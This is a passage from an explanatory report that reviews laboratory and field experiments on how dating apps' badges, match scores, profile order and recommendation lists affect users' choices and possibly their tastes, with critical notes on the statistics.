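| Experiment and setting | Effect of the badge | Effect of repeated exposure |
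|---|---|---|
| 3, dating | d = 0.24, p = .083 | d = 0.24, p = .003 |
| 4, dating | d = 0.21, p = .097 | d = 0.41, p < .001 |
| 4, politics | d = 0.49, p < .001 | d = 0.26, p = .310 |

Here *d* is the gap between the average ratings of the favoured faces and the others, in standard deviations. The *p* value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below .05. The effects are small. If ratings of dates vary about as much as ratings of politicians did in Experiment 2, a *d* of 0.24 is about a third of a point on the nine-point scale, and 0.41 is a little over half a point.

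Agudo and Matute conclude that covert influence works better in dating and open advice works better in politics. They speculate that people see dating as a matter of taste and would rather get advice about it from a friend than from an algorithm.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In Experiment 3 the badge and the repeated exposure had effects of the same size, and the three groups' responses did not differ significantly (p = .087). Two results can fall on opposite sides of the .05 threshold without differing from each other.

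The badge's effect also missed the significance threshold only because of a strict correction. Its test statistics (t = 2.68 and 2.80) would normally give p values of about .008 and .005. The published p values fit a correction for comparing every pair of averages, with 15 pairs in Experiment 3 and 28 in Experiment 4. Few of those comparisons matter here, and Agudo and Matute had predicted before Experiment 3 that the badge would work. The exposure results remained significant under the same correction, so the evidence for exposure is stronger.

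The best support for their conclusion is a three-way interaction in Experiment 4 (p = .018), in which the advantage of exposure over the badge differed between dating and politics. But slightly more than half of that difference comes from the politicians, for whom the badge did better. For dating alone, the reported statistics imply p values of about .45 in Experiment 3 and .14 in Experiment 4 for the difference between exposure and the badge. Both methods probably make people slightly more willing to write, and exposure may have the larger effect. No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

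The exposure was covert only in that participants didn't know its purpose. Agudo and Matute didn't try to hide the repetition, and hiding it might have spoiled the effect. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, people found faces more pleasant with repetition when they consciously saw them (d = 0.86), but not when the researchers suppressed the faces from awareness (d = 0.06). To use this effect, an app would have to let Daichi consciously see Rina more than once, perhaps by putting her back in his list after he skipped her.

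If he then warmed to Rina, this would be a taste effect in the full sense only if he also came to prefer new women who resembled her. The badge is easier to classify because any effect it has is a belief effect.

### When people follow the algorithm's advice

Open advice had a clearer effect in an earlier experiment. In *Online dating system design and relational decision making*, Tong, Hancock and Slatcher (2016) asked single American students to create a dating profile and describe the partner they wanted. A week later, the students returned to view profiles that supposedly belonged to other participants.

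In the main comparison, 48 students browsed four profiles and chose one. Another 35 chose from the same four, but an experimenter told them that an algorithm had selected all four as compatible and had identified one as their "most optimal match". No algorithm had run, and the experimenter named the same person as everyone's best match. Of the 35, 19 chose that person. About nine would have done so if all four had been equally popular.

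The label always went to the same profile, so some of the 19 who chose it may have preferred that person anyway. Among the 48 students who browsed without advice, choices were fairly even, and the reported test statistic implies that no profile was chosen by more than 17 of them. So 54% chose the profile when it was labelled, compared with at most 35% when it was not. If the true share without the label was 35%, the difference could still be due to chance, but that share was probably lower.

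This doesn't necessarily conflict with the weak effect of the compatibility badge. Agudo and Matute's participants rated each person separately, and half of the people they rated had the badge. Tong and colleagues' students had to pick one person from four similarly attractive ones, so a slight increase in liking could decide whom they picked. The students had also supplied real information about themselves and heard the advice from an experimenter in person. Dating app users often face a choice closer to the students', since they can't write to everybody.

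The students with the labelled match also felt more in control of their choice, even though the recommendation was made up. They averaged 4.77 on a seven-point scale, against 4.03 for those who browsed without advice (p = .03).

Having no alternatives seemed to reduce the feeling of control. In a smaller study of 43 students, Tong and colleagues compared browsing four profiles with receiving a single match from the algorithm. Feelings of control averaged 4.45 for browsing and 3.37 for the single match (p = .02). The students who browsed had more profiles and also chose without an algorithm, so the study can't separate the two effects. Neither study found a significant overall difference in how much students wanted to pursue the person. Tong and colleagues argue that control made students more satisfied with their decision, which in turn made them keener on the partner. But they didn't assign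 satisfaction at random, and some students may have felt more satisfied because they liked the person.

People may also rate a whole list more highly if they think an app has tailored it to them. Eugene Cho, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues tested this in *How do we like our online dates* (2022). They randomly assigned 184 people to describe the partner they wanted, describe themselves, do both or do neither. Everyone then saw the same eight suggested dates, apart from the choice of men or women. Those who had done both considered the largest share worth dating, and their share was significantly larger than that of people who had done neither.

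This is close to a pure belief effect because the supposed tailoring changed nothing in the list. However, the groups answered different questions, and describing an ideal partner might affect how someone judges the next eight people, even if they don't believe the app used the answers. People with less skill and interest in new technology instead preferred the dates when there was no tailoring. In Penn State's *Tailoring affects people's perceptions of dates suggested by online dating apps*, Cho suggests that they may dislike sharing personal information online.

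OkCupid tested the idea outside the laboratory by giving its own users false match scores, as Pacific Standard's *Can You Make Two People Like Each Other* describes.

### How a predicted rating affects a later one

A prediction can also influence how people judge an experience they have already had. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen.

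In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review experiments on films, television programmes, songs and jokes. The researchers raised or lowered the predicted ratings they showed people, then asked people for their own ratings. Moving the prediction by one star on a five-star scale moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened even when people had just watched the programme or read the joke, so poor memory can't be the whole explanation.

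In one set of experiments, participants listened to songs and named the price they would pay, up to 99 cents. An extra star in the predicted rating raised their price by almost 20%, so people were not simply copying a number from one scale to another.

Adomavicius and colleagues call this preference pollution, because recommenders learn from the ratings as if they were independent evidence of what people like. Suppose an app asks users to rate their dates out of five and shows Daichi a predicted rating of 4 for an evening he would otherwise have given a 3. If the prediction shifted his rating by as much as in the experiments, he would give 3.35. The app's error would appear to be 0.65 instead of 1, or about a third smaller. The app would then use the inflated rating to choose his next matches.

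None of the reviewed experiments used people as the items, and the size of the effect might be different for a date. An evening with someone provides much more information than a joke, which could weaken the influence of the predicted rating. But the prediction could also change the date itself, as well as someone's judgement of it, whereas a joke stays the same whatever rating the listener saw. If Daichi expects to get on well with Rina, he may be friendlier to her, and she may respond.

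The bias seems to come from seeing a rating. When researchers gave people lists of top recommendations without predicted ratings, they found no detectable bias in later ratings. They also tested seven ways of displaying the prediction, and none removed the bias, although graphics reduced it compared with numerals. Average ratings from other users had about as much influence as personalized predictions, and showing both together had no more influence than showing one. For dating apps, this suggests that displaying "92% match" on a profile could bias users' judgments in a way that placing the profile first in a list would not.

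Anchoring probably changes people's beliefs, because they treat the prediction as evidence about how much they enjoyed something. It doesn't show that they now value different qualities in films, let alone in partners.

### The order in which people see faces and facts

The order of a list can also affect choices when there are no numbers. In *Love at second sight*, Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais (2016) had people judge a series of unfamiliar faces as attractive or unattractive, in a task that imitated swiping. People were more likely to call a face attractive if the previous face was attractive.

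If Daichi sees Rina just after Mio, who is very attractive, Rina may get a like that she wouldn't have got elsewhere in the list. This is best seen as a menu effect, because the surrounding faces change his choice without necessarily changing his tastes. But an app that learns from his likes might record the like as a preference for women similar to her.

The order of information within a profile matters too. In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos (2022) built a simulated dating site and analysed the choices of 1,907 unpaid volunteers. The volunteers first answered questions about an ideal partner, such as whether that person should enjoy camping, hiking or fishing, and marked some questions as unimportant. Each then judged 15 invented people, five of them Asian, five Black and five White. The researchers used computer-generated faces that raters had found similarly attractive. They also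 gave each racial group the same range of match scores, from 20% to 100%, so for every Black profile there was a White profile that met the volunteer's stated wishes equally well.

To measure anti-Black bias, Ma and Gajos compared these pairs. A volunteer scored 1 for liking only the White person, −1 for liking only the Black person and 0 for treating both alike. After making their choices, 1,338 volunteers said that race had not been an important factor. In the ordinary swipe designs, which put the photo and name first, these volunteers had an average score of 0.043 (p = .008). That is about four extra choices in favour of the White person per 100 pairs. It matches the proportions of profiles they liked, which were 62% for White people and 58% for Black people. (The paper also reports that volunteers chose only the White person in 25% of pairs and only the Black person in 15%, which would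 imply a much larger bias and doesn't fit its other figures.)

Among volunteers who said that race hadn't mattered, men scored 0.09 and women scored 0.00. Volunteers of both sexes who said race had mattered scored 0.23.

Another group saw the profile's answers first and the photo and name last. Among those who said race hadn't mattered, the average bias fell from 0.043 to 0.012. The odds of a choice more favourable to the White person were 22% lower (odds ratio 0.78, p = .018). The change came from the men, whose average fell from 0.09 to 0.03. The share of profiles that volunteers liked also rose, from 58% to 65% for Black profiles and from 62% to 66% for White ones.

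The experiment provides less evidence against match scores. Half of the photo-first designs displayed a score, and Ma and Gajos found no significant difference in bias between those designs and the others. This doesn't show that the scores caused the bias, although they didn't prevent it. The experiment shows that seeing the photo first led to more biased choices than seeing the answers first, but it can't show that swiping makes people more biased than they would be at a party.

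Even that result needs some caution, because another design with the same change of order didn't significantly reduce bias. It put the answers first and then let people reconsider after seeing the match score. Ma and Gajos suggest that the extra step may have been too demanding or tedious.

They also conclude that putting answers first doesn't affect people who consider race important, but the experiment doesn't show that these people react differently from everyone else. Their odds ratio was 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 for everyone else. There were only 569 of them, so the estimate was less precise and not statistically significant. It's also uncertain who belongs in which group, because volunteers answered the question about race after choosing, when they may have been describing how they wished to see their choices.

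Ma and Gajos attribute the result to first impressions, since a photo influences how people interpret whatever they read next. That would make this a belief effect, though the researchers didn't ask volunteers what they believed about each person. A menu effect can't explain the result, because both designs used the same pool of people, and nothing here suggests that the volunteers acquired new tastes in a few minutes. The result is a problem for a system that learns from likes, because it would infer a different attitude to race from the same man's likes depending on where the app put the photo.

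### Changing what people find attractive

The closest laboratory evidence of a taste effect comes from research on body preferences. Boothroyd, Tovée and Pollet (2012), in *Visual Diet versus Associative Learning as Mechanisms of Change*, showed women pictures of heavier or thinner women and measured their preferences for body size before and afterwards. Seeing the pictures shifted those preferences. Jacques, Evans and Boothroyd (2021), in *Experimental manipulation of muscularity preferences through visual diet and associative learning*, ran a similar experiment with pictures of men and participants of both sexes. Participants preferred muscular men less after seeing men without much muscle.

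These experiments concern a general preference for a kind of body, not just the effect of mere exposure to a particular face. They suggest how a dating recommender could produce a taste effect. If an app notices that a woman likes muscular men and fills her list with them, she may come to find less muscular men less appealing, including men she meets elsewhere.

Several steps in that account remain untested. The 2012 participants were women judging other women's bodies, so their ratings may reflect ideals of beauty more than preferences in partners. A shift in ratings could also reflect a temporary change in what looks normal. And people choose partners for many reasons besides their bodies, so someone might rate muscular men slightly higher after an hour on an app and still fall for the same kind of person as before.

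Jacques and colleagues also included pictures of men with high-status clothing and posture, and the results supported the idea that people learn to prefer bodies they associate with status. Something similar might happen on a dating app if the muscular men it recommends are also the ones who take expensive holidays. The user could then learn from a link between muscle and wealth that the recommender had exaggerated by its choice of profiles.

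We know little about how long such changes last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an experiment in which people chose between faces and sometimes received false feedback about which one they had chosen. On the first day, the average gap in attractiveness ratings between the chosen and rejected faces was 0.91 on a standardised scale after true feedback, but only 0.38 after false feedback. The next day, the gaps were 0.58 and 0.55, so the effect had practically disappeared. Only 25 people completed the second set of ratings, which is too few to rule out a small lasting effect.

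A dating app, however, can renew its influence every day, and research on politics suggests that repetition may matter. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, published in 2025, found that repeated exposure to similarly biased online content could produce increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. Unlike voters and laboratory participants, daters also get responses from the people they choose. If Daichi becomes more interested in a certain kind of woman but none of them reply, he may lose that interest faster than the app's recommendations can build it.

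## Experiments run on working dating platforms

Dating companies can run experiments on people who are looking for a real partner and can turn each other down. They can give a feature to a random half of their users, then record who writes to whom and who replies. But they mostly count messages and matches, which can rise or fall without any change in what people want.

### False match scores on OkCupid

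OkCupid calculates a match percentage for each pair of users from their answers to questions. In July 2014 one of its founders disclosed in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014) that the site had shown some users false percentages. High percentages went with longer conversations, but the company worried that this was only because users believed them. OkCupid therefore told pairs with a true match of 30% that their match was 90%. It also told some well-matched pairs that they were badly matched.

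The table shows how often a first message led to a conversation, which OkCupid defined as an exchange of four messages:

| | Site displayed 30% | Site displayed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True match 30% | 10% | 17% |
| True match 90% | 16% | Highest of the four |

The 10% figure comes from CNNMoney's *OkCupid set up bad dates in 'an experiment'* (2014), and the 16% and 17% figures come from Refinery29 (2014). Rudder describes the fourth combination, a good match with a true label, as the ideal one. According to The Society Pages (2014), OkCupid took pairs with true matches of 30%, 60% and 90% and displayed a random rating that was wrong two-thirds of the time. This implies a table of nine combinations, with these four results at the corners.

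Among badly matched pairs, showing a falsely high score raised the conversation rate by 7 percentage points. Among pairs shown a low score, the rate was 6 points higher for those who were actually well matched. Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility works as well as the truth. But he gave no sample sizes, so we can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

Another problem with the comparison is that the rates cover only pairs in which somebody sent a first message, and users sent more first messages when the site displayed a high score. Someone who writes to an apparent 30% match probably has another reason to, such as an attractive photo. The senders in the two columns were therefore different kinds of people, even if OkCupid assigned the scores at random. The experiment shows that the displayed score changed behaviour, but the 7-point difference doesn't measure how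 much more two given people liked each other because of it.

The effect came from what people believed about the score, and two people who exchanged four messages might only have given each other a longer chance because of it. OkCupid corrected the scores afterwards. In Zwillich and Rudder's interview, *It's Not OK Cupid*, Rudder says that the site notified every user who had sent a message under a test percentage. Rudder's post doesn't report whether their interest fell back once they knew the truth.

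### Seven hours without photos

On 15 January 2013, OkCupid removed every photo from its site for seven hours to promote a blind-date app. Activity dropped, but among those who stayed, 44% more people responded to first messages, according to CMSWire's *OKCupids Secret Formula for Finding Love Revealed*. When the photos came back at 4 p.m., 2,200 people were in the middle of conversations that had started without photos, and OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder says these conversations "melted away".

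Talking without photos probably didn't teach people to care less about looks, or more of the conversations would have survived when the photos returned. But a few hours is little time to change anyone's taste. OkCupid also compared the day with an ordinary Tuesday, not with a random group of users who kept their photos, and people who dislike dating without photos could log off. Most likely, users imagined the person they were talking to, formed hopes about them, and revised those hopes when they saw the photo.

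Rudder also looked at people who had used the blind-date app. Women enjoyed their dates about equally whatever their partner looked like, and the results for men were similar. On the main site, the same women judged men's looks as strictly as everyone else did. Rudder doesn't say whether they made those judgements before or after the dates, so we can't tell whether a good evening with a plain man affected them. A recommender that learns from clicks would therefore give looks much more weight than they seem to have had on the dates.

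### Browsing without being seen

Academic researchers working with dating companies ran the larger trials. Bapna, Ramaprasad and colleagues (2016), in *One-Way Mirrors in Online Dating*, studied 100,000 new users of a major North American site. The site normally tells users who has visited their profile, but users can pay to hide their visits. The researchers gave 50,000 randomly chosen users this feature free for a month, and 98% of them left it on. The analysis covered active heterosexual users who didn't already pay for a subscription.

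When people could browse anonymously, women viewed 14% more profiles and men viewed 8% more. The share of women who viewed at least one other woman's profile rose from 6.8% to 8.1%, and the share of men who viewed at least one other man's profile rose from 7.4% to 8.3%. Among white women, the share who viewed someone of another race rose from 58% to 61%. Men's interracial viewing did not change significantly.

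The researchers note that heterosexual users may look at their own sex to check the competition, so the extra viewing under anonymity doesn't necessarily reflect hidden desires. It also didn't lead to significantly more messages to people of the same sex or of another race. But messages were never anonymous, so the lack of a significant increase doesn't prove that users had no interest.

Anonymity also reduced matches, defined as exchanges of at least three messages. Women's matches fell by 14%, from 4.1 to 3.5 a month. Men's fell by 6%, which was not statistically significant. On this site a woman could visit a man's profile, appear in his list of recent visitors and wait for him to write. Anonymous browsing removed that signal, and the number of messages a woman received from men she had viewed but not written to fell from 0.63 to 0.25. Men also lost messages of this kind, but they depended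 on them less because they started most of their matches themselves.

Women with anonymity also replied to 16.0% of the people who wrote to them, compared with 17.8% in the control group. Their matches were no more attractive by the site's ratings than the control group's, which suggests that their standards had not risen.

Bapna and colleagues tracked users for a month after the free feature ended. Viewing, messaging and matching returned to the control group's levels, and the gap in matches was gone by the first week. This is some evidence against a lasting change in how active people were, but it doesn't show whether a month of private browsing widened anyone's interests. We would need to know whom they viewed in that final month to tell. The researchers also caution that their data can't show whether there were long-term differences.

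### Lists based on other people's preferences

Shi and Zhang (2019), in *Your Preference or Mine?*, changed the recommendations themselves. They worked with an American dating site that had more than a million registered users but had never offered personal recommendations. They randomly assigned 5,559 men and 5,196 women to one of four lists, each with 100 people and a title explaining it:

- "People you might prefer" contained people similar to those the user had visited or written to.
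- "People who might prefer you" contained people similar to those who had visited or written to the user.
- "People who you might prefer and who might prefer you" drew on people with whom the user had exchanged visits and messages.
- "System Recommendation", the control list, showed the site's most popular users in random order.

Over the next week, women sent more messages to recommended people with any of the three personal lists than with the control list. For men, the increase was clear only with the list "People who might prefer you". Both sexes got more matches from the two lists that used the other side's preferences than from the list based only on their own, partly because the people they wrote to were more likely to answer.

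The lists also affected whom people chose. Users shown "People you might prefer" tended to write to the more popular people on their list, while users shown "People who might prefer you" wrote to people slightly less popular than those they passed over. If Daichi had received the second list, the app's log would show him choosing less popular women than before, and the app might treat this as a change in his taste.

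Shi and Zhang could check this because everyone still had the site's ordinary search tool, which covered the same pool of people but gave no information about who might like whom. When users found people through search, the groups did not differ significantly in how many messages they sent or in how popular the recipients were. So the study found no evidence that the men and women who chose less popular people from their lists had also started to choose less popular people through search.

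This trial comes closest of those described here to giving everybody a common menu. Its result points towards menu and belief effects but can't separate them, because each list differed in both its title and its contents. The check is also rather weak. Compared with the control group, men shown "People who might prefer you" chose recommended women who scored about 0.04 points lower on the site's popularity measure, and the margin of error in the search results is just wide enough to include a drop of the same size. Users ran their own searches, so they didn't all see the same profiles, and the researchers followed them for only a week. Popularity is only one quality that people might come to value differently.

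### Knowing who has already said yes

Unlike Shi and Zhang's lists, which predicted who might like a user, another trial told users who already had. In 2016 a North American platform divided 100,000 new users into two equal groups and gave one a paid feature for 30 days. The feature displayed a heart icon when someone who had already liked the user appeared on the screen. Users in the control group had to like the person first to find out. *So, Who Likes You?* (2022) reports that women with the feature sent 7.4% more messages, and that matches rose by 14.4% for women and 11.5% for men.

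Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, used the same experiment to study why couples tend to resemble each other. They analysed 15,805 heterosexual users who viewed profiles one at a time on the mobile app. The table describes matches that began when one of these users wrote to somebody who had already liked them:

| Difference between the two people | Without the icon | With the icon |
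|---|---|---|
| Age gap | 4.1 years | 4.5 years |
| Of different races | 57% | 61% |
| Of different body types | 57% | 63% |
| Gap in popularity, on a three-level scale | 0.93 | 0.88 |

Users with the icon matched with people less like themselves in age, race, body type and education, but more like themselves in popularity. All these differences were statistically significant, though several only narrowly. The researchers found no consistent pattern when users wrote to people who hadn't liked them, a case in which the icon gave them little information.

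To explain the change, Yoo and colleagues estimated how likely each pair was to match from their profiles alone. People who differed more were generally less likely to match, and the icon had the largest effect on these unlikely pairs. When a woman had liked a man but their profiles made a match unlikely, the icon raised the chance that he would write to her by 5.8 percentage points, from about 25%. When their profiles made a match likely, the rise was only 2.7 points and not statistically significant. The pattern was the same for women.

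Some of the apparent preference for similar people therefore came from guesses about who would reply. Suppose Daichi skips Mio, who is nine years older than he is, because he assumes she would ignore him. The app records a skip and may infer that he dislikes older women. If he sees a heart icon showing that she has already liked him, he writes to her. What he wants may be the same in both cases, but a recommender that learned from the skip would have stopped showing him women he would gladly have met.

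Any estimate of how much of the similarity comes from such guesses depends on a model. Yoo and colleagues estimated users' preferences and the costs of approaching someone, including the anxiety of not being liked back. They then simulated a market without those costs using the Gale–Shapley algorithm, in which one side makes offers in order of preference and the other side keeps its best offer so far, until no two people would rather be with each other than with the partners they have. When men made the offers, the costs accounted for about 14% of men's matching by age, 24% by years of schooling, 26% by race and 88% by popularity. On these estimates, preferences explain most of the similarity in age, education and race, but couples of equal popularity formed mainly because people avoided approaching anyone they thought wouldn't like them back.

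The model assumes that the icon changes what a user expects, but not how much the user would enjoy being with that person. That may be wrong, since many people find somebody more attractive after learning that the person likes them. If so, part of the effect would be a change in how users felt about Mio, but it still wouldn't show that they had come to prefer older women. After the first week, the icon no longer significantly increased likes, and its effect on messages had weakened.

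Platforms can also tell users how many other people are competing for someone's attention. *Managing Congestion in a Matching Market via Demand Information Disclosure* describes a randomised trial of this on a large mobile dating platform. Matching improved most when the platform also told users that a person in demand has limited capacity to respond. This also looks like a belief effect, and it came mainly from men and from users who relied on sending messages to get matches.

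### Changing the size and shape of the menu

Dongwon Lee, Hyungsoo Lim and their co-researchers ran an experiment with 6,327 users of a large South Korean dating platform (HKUST, 2022). They divided the users into four groups with different limits on how many potential partners a user could view and select. Raising the limit for men produced the most activity, while raising it for women produced the most matches.

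With more capacity, men became more selective and women less so. The researchers attribute the men's response to having more choice and the women's to competition. A man who turns down women he would once have accepted may have raised his threshold for saying yes without changing how he ranks them. To establish that tastes had changed, the researchers would have needed to show a change in the ranking itself.

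Sekiya and colleagues tested the opposite kind of limit on CoupLink by capping the number of likes or mutual likes that each woman could expect from the day's recommendations. CoupLink's usual ranking favours women who log in often and readily like men back, so it shows the same few women to many men. CoupLink introduced the cap in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept the old ranking in Kansai and Tokai. The researchers then compared how outcomes changed in the three regions.

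They also adjusted their measure of success for crowding. They assume that a woman who gets several mutual likes on the same day pursues only one of them, chosen at random. If she can expect *μ* mutual likes, each counts as (1 − *e*^(−*μ*))/*μ* of an "effective" one. When *μ* = 2, each counts as 0.43, so the two she expects count as 0.86 together.

Within two weeks of the recommendations, men in Kanto had sent more likes than predicted from the comparison. Across all women, though, the chance of a mutual like barely changed and messaging fell. The results were favourable only after the researchers excluded the top 0.1% of women's daily records, which belonged to women who received very many likes but seldom exchanged messages. In the remaining records, likes, effective mutual likes and the chance of getting at least one all rose. The exclusion is understandable, but it removes the women whose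 exposure the method was designed to reduce.

Daichi lives in Tokyo, so during the trial he would have seen fewer of the most popular women and liked more of the others. The trial was designed to produce this menu effect, so the researchers did not need to ask whether he still preferred the women he no longer saw.

### How recent matches affect later likes

A user's success on an app can also affect their next choices. Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, found that users like fewer of the profiles they see next when they have just had matches. They worked with an American app that had about 800,000 active users and showed each one three to nine profiles a day.

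A correlation between matches and later likes can't show that one affects the other. Somebody who has had a good date outside the app may become choosier for a while, which would reduce both. Researchers also can't assign matches at random, because a match requires the other person's consent. Rios and colleagues got around these problems by using a change to the app's algorithm.

For each user, the app keeps a backlog of people who have liked the user but whom the user hasn't yet seen. If the user likes somebody from the backlog, they match at once. Until 17 May 2019, the app showed backlog members only if they had logged in during the previous 45 days. It then dropped that rule, and some users began to see people who had liked them long ago and had since stopped using the app.

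The researchers compared 6,412 users who saw at least one of these inactive people with 8,398 similar users who had inactive people in their backlogs but didn't see them. The second group didn't see them for reasons unrelated to their own dating lives, such as the inactive person having disabled their profile, moved away or stopped being single. Seeing an inactive person gave users about 0.23 extra matches on average. The researchers then looked at each user's next login, within a few days.

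Each extra match reduced the chance of liking a new profile by 3.2 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. (The paper calls these percentages, but they are average marginal effects on a probability, which are measured in points.) For a user who normally likes 40% of profiles, as users in Houston did, one more match would lower that to about 34–37%. The extra matches were with people who had stopped using the app, but the period was too short for users to notice that they weren't replying, so simply having a match seems to have been enough to make users like fewer profiles.

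Users in the first group also saw different profiles, often attractive ones, which could have made the next day's profiles look worse by comparison. Rios and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the profiles each user had seen, which reduces this concern but may not remove it. They suggest that people with new matches have less time for further conversations or feel more hopeful about getting a date soon. Either would make a user less keen on another match without changing the kind of person they want.

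The researchers built this effect into a new algorithm. Each day, it estimates how many matches different lists would produce that day and the next, then subtracts a penalty for the likes those matches would prevent later. In simulations, when a user had several recent matches, the algorithm held back people in the backlog for later, unless the backlog was already large. It also showed more attractive profiles to users with more recent matches, to encourage them to keep liking people.

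Suppose Rina has already liked Daichi, who normally has a 40% chance of liking her back. He has had two matches since he last logged in, and each lowers that chance by 5 points, so today it is 30%. If he skips her, the app will never show him her profile again. The algorithm may therefore wait to show it to him until a day when he has fewer new matches.

The app tried the algorithm in Houston for a week in August 2020 and kept its old one in Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth:

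| Market | Matches in the week before | Matches in the test week |
|---|---|---|
| Houston | 704 | 890 |
| Austin | 901 | 836 |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 1,113 | 1,168 |

After adjusting for changes elsewhere, Rios and colleagues estimate that the algorithm produced about 27 extra matches a day in Houston, a 27% increase. Users there gave fewer likes than in the week before, 10,091 compared with 11,083, but more of those likes led to matches. The new algorithm freely chose only 38% of the profiles, and the company's own rules determined the rest.

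Most of that gain probably came from better predictions of who would like whom and from giving more weight to whether the other person would say yes. In the simulations, these two changes accounted for about 80% of the extra matches, and allowing for the effect of recent matches accounted for the other 20%. The field test couldn't separate these contributions.

Even so, the Houston trial put into practice what the formal models only described. Its recommender predicted how its own recommendations would change users' later behaviour and planned its lists accordingly. Its objective rewarded it for keeping users willing to say yes, so the influence here was on how readily they liked anyone at all. The same method could work with any other effect a company learned to predict, including an effect on taste.

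### A trial that could detect a change in taste

None of these trials showed groups of people different profiles for weeks and then gave everyone the same choices. To test whether seeing many hikers makes people want a partner who hikes, a dating platform could randomly assign new users to two groups for eight weeks. Hikers would make up 60% of the profiles shown to one group and 20% of those shown to the other. The two sets of profiles would be alike in age, attractiveness and predicted chance of a reply, and would carry no scores or labels.

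Both groups would then receive ordinary recommendations for four weeks, so that any brief effect of familiarity could wear off. After that, everyone would judge the same 40 people in the same order. These would be real members who hike and who had agreed to let the app hide this from half of the viewers. For each participant, the app would randomly choose 20 profiles that mentioned hiking and 20 that didn't, so that differences in the faces couldn't explain a preference for hikers. Participants would also take a similar test before the eight weeks began.

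The trials above suggest two precautions. Yoo and colleagues found that people avoid those they expect to turn them down, so participants should know that everyone in the test has agreed to talk to anybody who likes them. Otherwise, a man whose earlier messages to hikers had gone well might choose hikers because he expects them to reply. Rios and colleagues' results mean that a group with more recent matches would like fewer people of every kind, so the researchers should compare the gap between each person's likes for hikers and for others, rather than total likes.

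Participants should also make up a small share of the platform's users. If half the men in a city were shown three times as many women who hike, those women would receive more messages and might answer fewer of them, including messages from men in the comparison group. Participants in the heart-icon trial made up less than 1% of the platform's members, and fewer than 0.5% of participants interacted with one another.

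People who leave the app are harder to study. A man who falls in love with a hiker he meets there will delete the app, and he may be the person whose taste changed most. The researchers would have to invite everyone who started the trial, including those who left, to take the final test, and probably pay them. They could also hold an event where both groups met the same people in person, to see whether any difference between the groups carried over.

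Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose people like about a quarter of the test profiles, and their underlying preference for hikers over others varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The researchers would then need about 1,100 people in each group to finish the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 2 points. Bapna and colleagues had 50,000 in each group, though many were inactive.

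If the two groups chose alike in the final test, any difference in their likes during the eight weeks was probably a menu or belief effect, or a change that soon wore off. If the first group still preferred hikers more strongly, the recommendations would have changed what its members chose from identical options a month after the lists returned to normal, though some members might only have discovered a preference they already had.

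The main obstacle is probably commercial. For eight weeks, the company would have to show people lists it didn't consider its best, and then pay to follow users who had stopped being customers. Testing a new button costs far less and shows within days whether matches have gone up.

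## Usage records and marriage statistics

Until a platform runs such a trial, researchers have to rely on ordinary usage records and marriage statistics. These cover more people and longer periods than most of the experiments. But nobody assigned the recommendations at random, so it is harder to tell why people chose as they did.

### Popular users appear more often

*Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Çeldir, Cho and Hwang, 2023) measured how much more often a major South Korean platform recommended popular users than others. The fuller account in Çeldir's dissertation, *Essays on Contemporary Matching and Allocation Problems* (2023), covers 198,857 men and 39,939 women over 15 months, though Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023) gives the period as three months. Each day the platform sent every user two cards, each with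 a photo and a few basic facts. The user could open a card to see the full profile and then send a message, which the other person could accept or ignore.

Users also rated the people they saw on a scale of 1 to 5. For each extra point in a person's average rating, the platform recommended them 64% more often, after adjusting for sex, age, region, religion, smoking, time on the platform and whether they had verified their name. If Mio averages 4 and Rina averages 2, and they are otherwise alike, the platform recommends Mio about 2.7 times as often (1.64 × 1.64). Even if men liked both women at the same rate, Mio would get about 2.7 times as many likes.

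The adjustment didn't account for how often people used the app, so part of the gap could arise because highly rated people log in more. The researchers also measure bias against equal exposure. A system that served each man's own preferences perfectly would still show widely liked women more often, so not all of the 64% is distortion.

To study why a platform would favour popular users, the researchers built a model in which the platform earns money from each message and chooses what share of the women it recommends to men are popular. A man writes to a woman if

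*P*(she accepts) × (*q* + *u*) ≥ *θ* + *r*

Here *u* is his personal liking for her, between 0 and 1, and *q* is a bonus that only popular women have. On the other side, *θ* is the value of his alternatives and *r* is what he gives up to send a message. Popular women accept fewer messages because they have better alternatives, and *α* sets how strong this effect is. Every woman also becomes choosier as she receives more messages, and *β* sets how much.

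A platform that maximises revenue favours popular women whenever *α* < 2/(2*q* + 1). Since *α* can't exceed 1, this holds for almost any *α* if *q* is 0.5 or less. A platform that maximises matches also needs the women to accept, so it has more reason to spread attention more evenly.

The revenue and match goals can lead to the same recommendations. Suppose *q* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.05. If popular women are no choosier than others (*α* = 0) and extra messages hardly bother anyone (*β* = 0.1), then in the model a platform pursuing either goal does best by recommending only popular women. If instead *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 1, the best share of popular women is 71% for revenue and about 45% for matches.

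The researchers then predicted real users' behaviour from the logs and simulated 15 months of recommendations for a sample of them:

| | Revenue goal | Match goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recommended to men: share who are popular | 69% | 52% | 45% |
| Resulting matches | 81,295 | 111,845 | 35,887 |
| Men recommended to women: share who are popular | 68% | 66% | 43% |
| Resulting matches | 44,793 | 45,443 | 16,316 |

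When the platform recommended men to women, aiming for matches and aiming for revenue gave nearly the same result, because popular men were only 19% more selective than other men. Popular women were 70% more selective than other women, so when the platform recommended women to men, aiming for matches produced 38% more matches than aiming for revenue.

Çeldir concludes that some bias against unpopular users can raise both revenue and matches. The simulation is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the table, because the random lists, unlike the others, give everyone an equal chance of appearing and also ignore what each user likes. A fairer test would keep the personal predictions and equalise only the exposure, as CoupLink's cap on popular women partly did.

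### Why like counts can mislead

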